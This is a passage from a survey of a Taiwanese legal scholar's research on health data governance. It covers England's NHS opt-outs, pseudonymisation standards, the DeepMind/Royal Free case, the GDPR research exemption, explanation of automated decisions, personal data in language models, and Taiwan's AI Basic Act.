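Ho's article appeared four months after the judgment and offered England as a reference for Taiwan's lawmakers. In 2012 England passed a statute that gave a central body, later called NHS Digital, the legal basis to combine health records from across the National Health Service (NHS). Ho examined this statute, the body's governance, the opt-out and its exceptions, and the NHS's efforts to win public trust.

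Taiwan has since adopted a dedicated statute too. This is weak evidence of Ho's influence, because the Court had already ordered the legislature to amend existing laws or pass a new one. The ministry and the insurance agency keep their own databases, and Taiwan did not create a separate body like NHS Digital.

England's care.data programme, launched in 2013, was meant to collect patient records in a national database without asking each patient. The authorities cancelled it in 2016 after a public outcry. Ho and Janos Meszaros studied the revised opt-out in *Building trust and transparency?* and found some of its exceptions too broad. One let the health service ignore an opt-out if the data were "anonymised", a word that official documents used inconsistently. They warned that this could damage trust and repeat the failure of care.data.

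Meszaros, Ho and Corrales Compagnucci (2024), in *Nudging Consent & the New Opt-Out System*, explain which uses of their records patients could refuse. Under a "type 1" opt-out, a family doctor's practice did not share a patient's confidential records for purposes other than that patient's care. A "type 2" opt-out let the records reach NHS Digital but stopped it from passing on identifiable information for research and planning. Type 2 did not cover pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone else holds the key. In May 2018 the government replaced type 2 with a "national data opt-out", which did not cover pseudonymised data either. The government also stopped advertising type 1 and planned to abolish it in 2020.

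The chapter draws on the theory of nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any options. Sharing was the default, and most people keep the default. The official leaflet began with the benefits of sharing data and later advised readers, "You do not need to do anything if you are happy". Its only example of an exception to the opt-out was an epidemic. Meszaros and colleagues accept that governments may encourage sharing, but they argue that abolishing the type 1 opt-out would go beyond a nudge, because that opt-out was the only choice that really kept records within direct care.

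But a type 1 opt-out also removes patients from data that hospitals and planners may need, and the authors concede that some uses require complete data. Their argument is therefore a better case for telling patients about every available choice than for requiring every data system to offer the strongest one.

In March 2018, 2.42% of England's population had a type 2 opt-out, and a year later 2.74% had the national opt-out. Meszaros and colleagues suggested that the small rise might mean the publicity campaign had succeeded. By April 2022, according to figures in Hwang's dissent, the rate had roughly doubled to about 5.4%, though about 95% of people remained in the system.

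Taiwan's opt-out is broader than England's in that it also stops the supply of pseudonymised insurance data for research. But like England's, it does not keep records out of the central databases. The agency still sends the ministry a coded copy of the records of people who have opted out.

The agency's notice to people applying to opt out begins by describing how much their data contribute to medicine and public health in Taiwan. The agency's question-and-answer sheet explains the benefits of staying in, but addresses the risks only by listing security measures.

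Wong Yi-hung (翁逸泓), a law professor at Shih Hsin University, draws a similar lesson from England in *健保資料庫案後的健康資料再利用法制* (2025). He attributes England's problem to a lack of trust between government and public over security, transparency and control. England tried to remedy this with trusted research environments, secure settings where researchers analyse data without taking them away. Taiwan's new law has a similar requirement. Wong nevertheless wants Taiwan to keep following the European Union's data protection model. Chang (2023) also recommends the GDPR and the then draft European Health Data Space as guides.

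### When data stop being personal

Much depends on whether coded records still count as personal data. In her March 2025 lecture, Ho compared three answers.

American health privacy rules allow an organisation to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, after which the data no longer count as protected personal information. These include names, most addresses, exact dates such as birthdays and admissions, record numbers and full-face images. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule does not account for what someone could learn by combining the remaining details with another database.

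Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal because whoever has the key can link them back to a person. The regulation exempts only anonymous data, which can no longer be used to identify anyone. Ho stressed that pseudonymisation is a safeguard and is not by itself a legal basis for using the data.

Ho's slide reads "standard not clear" for Taiwan. Part of the confusion comes from two laws with different standards. The PDPA's research clause accepts data that do not identify a specific person, and the Court has read this to include coded records. The Human Subjects Research Act has a much stricter standard, "de-linking", which means that nobody can ever connect the data to the person again. Under that Act, researchers who want to use material beyond the original consent need a new ethics review and new consent unless the material is de-linked. A coded record can therefore meet the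 PDPA's standard without counting as de-linked under the Act.

As a remedy, Ho suggests combining a privacy impact assessment with a data access committee. The assessment identifies risks to people before a project begins, and the committee decides who may use which data and on what terms. Unlike a fixed list, this approach can account for the particular dataset and what researchers might link it to.

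Hwang's dissent supports this remedy but also raises an objection to it. He found that the insurance agency deleted only names and addresses. It turned identity numbers, clinics and treatment dates into codes, so someone might still recognise a patient by comparing the records with other databases. He wanted the law to require removing more fields from the standard dataset, with a committee releasing extra details only to studies that needed them. But he warned that case-by-case oversight could substitute for real limits on what the state may do. A data access committee would have this weakness if it had no minimum standard to apply.

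The 2025 Act has not fully settled the matter. It defines pseudonymisation in nearly the same way as the GDPR and provides for a review panel that resembles a data access committee. But it does not require an impact assessment and leaves the method of pseudonymisation to the ministry's regulations.

### Testing a new use of hospital scans

Ho also presented the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which help decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected. The test applies when neither consent nor a specific law already covers the new use. It matters less for scientific research, which the GDPR's research exemption generally presumes to be compatible. But the factors still show what a reviewer should look at when, for example, a university team wants to study early signs of lung cancer using chest scans that a hospital took to diagnose patients.

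The link between the old and new purposes is fairly close, as both involve diagnosing chest disease. The link would be much weaker if an insurer wanted the scans to set premiums.

The hospital's data calls for more caution because it came from patients who needed treatment and were in no position to bargain over later uses. They might expect their hospital to learn from its cases, but not to send whole records to an outside company. Britain's data protection regulator made a similar point about patients' expectations when a London hospital shared records with Google DeepMind.

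The GDPR gives special protection to health data, including scans, which also counts against reuse. The likely consequences for patients depend on the study. A paper that reports only group results would probably do them little harm, but a leak could seriously harm someone by revealing their cancer to an employer.

The last factor is safeguards: the hospital could replace names with codes, keep the key to the codes itself and let the team work only on a secure computer. These measures would help the case for reuse, but they are one of five factors. The university study would probably pass and the insurer's plan would probably fail, even if both used the same coded scans.

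Ho's lecture included a 2018 letter from Taiwan's Ministry of Justice about the insurance agency's wish to open its medical images to outside users for AI development. The ministry advised that de-identifying the images under the PDPA's exceptions would remain within the original purpose, and that the PDPA would not apply to later use if the result was no longer personal data. The 2022 judgment makes the second point difficult to apply to individual insurance records, because the Court held that even processed records can always be traced back to the patient by some method.

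## AI research, automated decisions and generative AI

Ho's third line of research studies the transfer of health data to technology companies. One of her main cases is a London hospital trust that gave 1.6 million patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. She and Liao Chen (廖貞) wrote about it in *AI 個資爭議在英國與歐盟之經驗* (2020), and Ho used it again in her March 2025 lecture on the ethics review of AI projects.

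### Patient records for an app

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust, signed an agreement that let DeepMind process partial, identifiable records of patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind wanted them for Streams, a smartphone app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*.

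In her lecture, Ho listed the trust's failures: it had not obtained explicit consent, carried out a privacy impact assessment or consulted the regulators beforehand. It had shared too many records, in a way patients would not reasonably have expected, and told them too little. The trust had treated the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which English hospitals normally rely on implied consent. But DeepMind was using the records to test an app that many of the 1.6 million people would never need.

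The regulator ruled against the Royal Free trust alone because the trust was the data controller, and the 1998 Act placed its duties on controllers. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, a distinction Ho also pointed out. The GDPR has since given processors some duties of their own.

The case is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because Streams detected kidney injury with a standard NHS formula, not machine learning. The dispute was about a company's access to records, which would have raised the same problems with any software.

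Ho wants the partners in such public-private partnerships to state the public benefit and share it fairly. Streams, for example, could have become public property, or the NHS could have owned part of it or received some of the profits. Ho also asks for transparency and suggests a joint governance body to guide data sharing.

These terms concern fairness more than legality. A share of the profits would not have given the trust a legal basis for the transfer. A joint body might have asked why DeepMind needed so many records, but its members would need to be independent of both partners. In *Restoring Trust into the NHS*, Basu and Guinchard look instead to data protection law, which they describe as an "architecture of custody" for shared patient data.

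In May 2023 the High Court struck out a class claim by patients against Google and DeepMind, as Goodwin Procter's *EU/UK Privacy & Cybersecurity News Roundup* (2023) reported. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. This supports Ho's view that the partners should settle the terms before transferring any records.

Her lecture included a hospital application form that puts part of this into practice. Applicants must say whether outsiders, such as a company or a cloud provider, will use the hospital's records, who will own the resulting intellectual property, and what the hospital will get in return. However, these questions come under a heading about the interests of the hospital and its researchers, and they protect the hospital's share, which may never reach the patients.

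### Can companies use the research exemption?

In the European Union, a company has more freedom to use personal data if its work counts as scientific research. Under the GDPR's research exemption, research is presumed compatible with the original purpose of the data, and researchers can keep data for longer and sometimes refuse requests to erase it. According to the data protection guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project, EU or national law may also limit people's rights to see and correct their data and to restrict or object to its use, if those rights would seriously impair the research.

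In *Big Data and Scientific Research* (2018), Meszaros and Ho examined how England and Germany applied the exemption to health data. They found it unclear how strong the public interest in the research must be, how thoroughly researchers must de-identify the data, and which activities count as scientific research. The last point led them to ask, in their 2021 article *AI Research and Data Protection*, whether the same rules can apply to commercial and academic research.

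Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci (2019) give a hypothetical example in *The Interaction Between the GDPR Research Exemption and the Development of AI*. Google receives health data from a government to develop a medical app. After delivering the app, it uses the results and the coded data to develop a smartwatch. Because Google already knows a lot about its users, it can identify the patients and target them with new services. Developing the app serves the public, but this later use of the data may benefit only Google.

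Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci asked every data protection authority in the EU how it interpreted the exemption, and none had a clear answer. They warned that companies might choose the most lenient country. They proposed an EU definition of scientific research, stricter oversight similar to that of medical research, and a rule that data processed in the public interest must not lead to products that harm the rights of the people concerned. This work appears in slides that Ho did not co-write, though they share a title with a 2019 paper by her and Meszaros.

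The GDPR's preamble supports a broad reading of "scientific research", which it describes as including technological development, applied research and privately funded research. There are also practical reasons for this reading. Quinn (2021), in *Research under the GDPR*, points out that both public and private bodies do research that helps to treat diseases and supports the economy. Excluding companies would also make it harder for universities to work with them.

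But the preamble does not bind the courts, and it refers to the EU's aim of letting scientific knowledge circulate freely. Imperial College London's *Defining research* suggests that this aim may limit which private research qualifies. A company that keeps its results secret would fit the aim poorly. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a middle position, reserving the flexibility for genuine research that follows an ethical framework and aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing.

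EU regulators have since moved towards recognising companies' work as research, with conditions. On 15 April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted guidelines with a six-factor test for "genuine" research, according to LexBlog (2026). The Board consulted the public on them until 25 June. CIPL (2026), a think tank funded by a law firm and member companies, welcomed the guidelines' confirmation that for-profit research can qualify. Meta argued that the Board must not add safeguards beyond those in the GDPR, because only the legislature can create new duties.

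Manab (2026) objected that AI developers had already called their training runs "scientific research" to benefit from the exemption. Manab also noted that the guidelines' example about an AI company does not address the training of foundation models, the large general models behind many AI products. Such training is the hardest case for the test because it can produce both new knowledge and a commercial product.

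In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed a more lasting answer in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR and allow for research that may also serve a commercial interest. In June 2026 it was still a proposal, and Tampere University told the Board that the university had concerns about part of it.

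Even if companies qualify, their legal basis for using personal data may differ from that of universities. Tampere relies on its statutory duty to do research. A company without such a duty often relies on its "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned.

The research clause in Taiwan's PDPA applies according to who does the research, and it leaves out companies. Ho put a question mark beside "industry" in her lecture slides. This rule is easier to apply than a six-factor test, but a company may still benefit by working with a university. Neither approach deals directly with the smartwatch example, where the problem begins after the research has ended. To address that problem, the law would need to limit what a company may do with the results.

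### Explaining automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, on their own initiative under Articles 13 and 14 and on request under Article 15.

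Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but the articles do not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people could learn only how a system worked in general. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information had to be useful to the person, for instance in contesting a decision.

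Ho approached the dispute through due process in *由歐盟GDPR解釋權之困境探討人工智慧之正當法律程序* (2022), the record of her project from 2020 to 2021. Due process is the principle that people should receive notice, reasons and a fair hearing before an authority makes a serious decision against them. An explanation then has a practical purpose: if a hospital's system gives a patient low priority because it used someone else's test result, the patient needs to know which result it used, but does not need to understand every calculation.

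This approach is difficult to apply to the many automated decisions made by banks, insurers and employers, because due process developed mainly to restrain the state. A private company does not usually owe its customers a hearing, so a legislature would have to decide which private decisions are serious enough to require one.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the original dispute in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had argued that its scores were not decisions because the banks decided on the loans. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Companies therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another decide on the loan.

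The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that, after an automated credit check, refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

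These rulings are close to the due process approach, because their test for an explanation is whether the person can understand and use it. They still leave out many medical decisions, because Article 22 does not apply if a doctor looks at an AI system's advice and really makes up their own mind. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap with a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision.

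### Personal data inside language models

Ho's work on generative AI addresses the more basic problem of where the personal data are. Her chapter in *數位社會的智慧治理* (2026), a collection edited by the legal scholar Lee Chien-liang (李建良), starts with how models can absorb and reproduce their training data. A language model learns by adjusting a huge number of numerical values until it predicts text well. It does not keep a separate file on each person, but it can sometimes repeat names or other details from its training data.

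The chapter then discusses two difficulties in applying EU data protection law. The first is legitimate interest, the legal basis many developers rely on. A developer must show that it has a real interest, that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs people's rights. The last step is hard to judge when the developer has collected text from millions of people without their knowledge. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest in some cases.

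The second difficulty is erasure, because a developer cannot simply find and remove one person's data from a trained model the way a hospital can delete a patient's row from a database. The developer can delete the source text and retrain the model, which is expensive, or block certain answers, which leaves the learned values in place. The law is unclear about which of these a person can demand.

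Ho ends with accountability, and considers both transparency and a new definition of the data controller's responsibility. A hospital example shows why a new definition is needed. One company may train a model, another may adapt it for medical use, and a doctor may then enter a patient's notes. If the model's output later reveals something about the patient, each of them controlled only part of the process.

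Ho described the wider risks in a conference abstract, *AI 時代下的資料治理* (2025): the limits of personal data protection, ethical disputes over access to data, bias in training, and "hallucination", in which a model produces false content. She called for data governance that combines innovation with accountability. These concerns are widely shared, and her detailed work on data protection is more distinctive.

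### The AI Governance Laboratory

Ho's laboratory is mainly a place for discussion between disciplines. Academia Sinica lists eleven events between March 2024 and October 2025, on subjects including facial recognition, genomic data and gaps in responsibility for AI. Apart from Ho, Hung-Ju Chen (陳弘儒), an assistant research fellow at the same institute, took part most often. Many of the other speakers came from other institutes and universities, so speaking at an event does not imply membership of the laboratory.

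According to the programme for the generative AI workshop of 3 June 2025, Hen-Hsen Huang spoke about using TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, in public administration, and Bow-Yaw Wang spoke about auditing the fairness of AI with synthetic data. Other speakers compared AI rules in East Asia, Britain and Japan. Ho gave the last talk, on the challenges and prospects of governing generative AI.

The AI Governance Laboratory argues on its *About Us* page that the EU AI Act still relies on a risk-based logic, which may not deal well with unequal power over the risks and responsibilities of language models. It also says that the EU's system has not considered differences between languages and cultures. The laboratory thinks Taiwan, as a major user of traditional Chinese characters, should help shape international standards.

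Ho may not have written the laboratory's statement, but its call for "a dialogue between global norms and local forms" repeats a phrase she used in the titles of conference papers on biobanks and global health in 2014 and 2015.

The criticism of the risk-based logic is only partly right. Jung-Chin Kuo (郭戎晉), who also spoke at the workshop, explains in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？* that the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. However, EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties give smaller companies some of the information they lack but give little to the people the models affect.

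The point about language is stronger, because the Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to suit the place and setting of their use but has no general requirement that a language model work equally well in every language. Classifying systems by risk would not catch mistakes like the National Day error by Academia Sinica's trial chatbot. Kuo's worry is almost the opposite of the laboratory's. He thinks comprehensive regulation may fit the technology badly and cause unexpected harm.

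Ho herself spoke about the Act on 3 July 2025, in a session that the laboratory co-organised. Her talk, listed in Academia Sinica's *Critical Thinking in the AI Era* (2025), was titled "The Boundaries and Challenges of AI Governance: Reflections from the EU AI Act". The title suggests that she sees limits to the Act, but not that she shares all the laboratory's criticisms.

### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

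Taiwan's legislature passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Its twenty articles mostly set principles and assign tasks. The National Science and Technology Council is the central authority, and a cabinet committee coordinates policy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must draw up a framework for classifying risks, and the regulator for each sector then writes the detailed rules, as Chou Tsai-chieh (周采潔) explains in *「人工智慧基本法」簡介* (2026).

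Taiwan has therefore also chosen a risk-based approach, though a looser one than the EU's. The Act's aims include national cultural values, which is close to the laboratory's concern about language. But an aim does not set a standard that a model must meet, so much depends on the later rules.

### Emotional AI and the three stages

The newest project on Academia Sinica's list of Ho's grants is about "emotional AI". The term usually covers systems that infer feelings from a person's face, voice or words, and sometimes systems that imitate sympathy.

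The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The medical exception leaves open many of the questions Ho usually studies. For example, a clinic might use an app to detect depression from patients' voices. The recordings would reveal sensitive information, the app might misread people who speak another language or dialect, and a false result could affect a patient's treatment.

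Her "data–algorithms–action" framework would divide the legal questions in this case into three stages. The first is whether the developer could use the recordings, the second is whether the clinic could test and explain the app, and the third is what a doctor may do with the result and who is responsible for a mistake. A patient could have a good complaint at the third stage even if everyone had followed the rules on data. In her research statement, Ho says she wants to know how technology redistributes knowledge and decision-making power.

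The stages are harder to separate in generative AI. If a model can repeat its training data, the data problem carries over into the algorithm stage, and a doctor who enters new notes may create another data problem while acting on the model's answer. Ho's chapter on generative AI addresses this overlap under data protection law, but the framework still needs a rule on who is responsible when one event involves all three stages.
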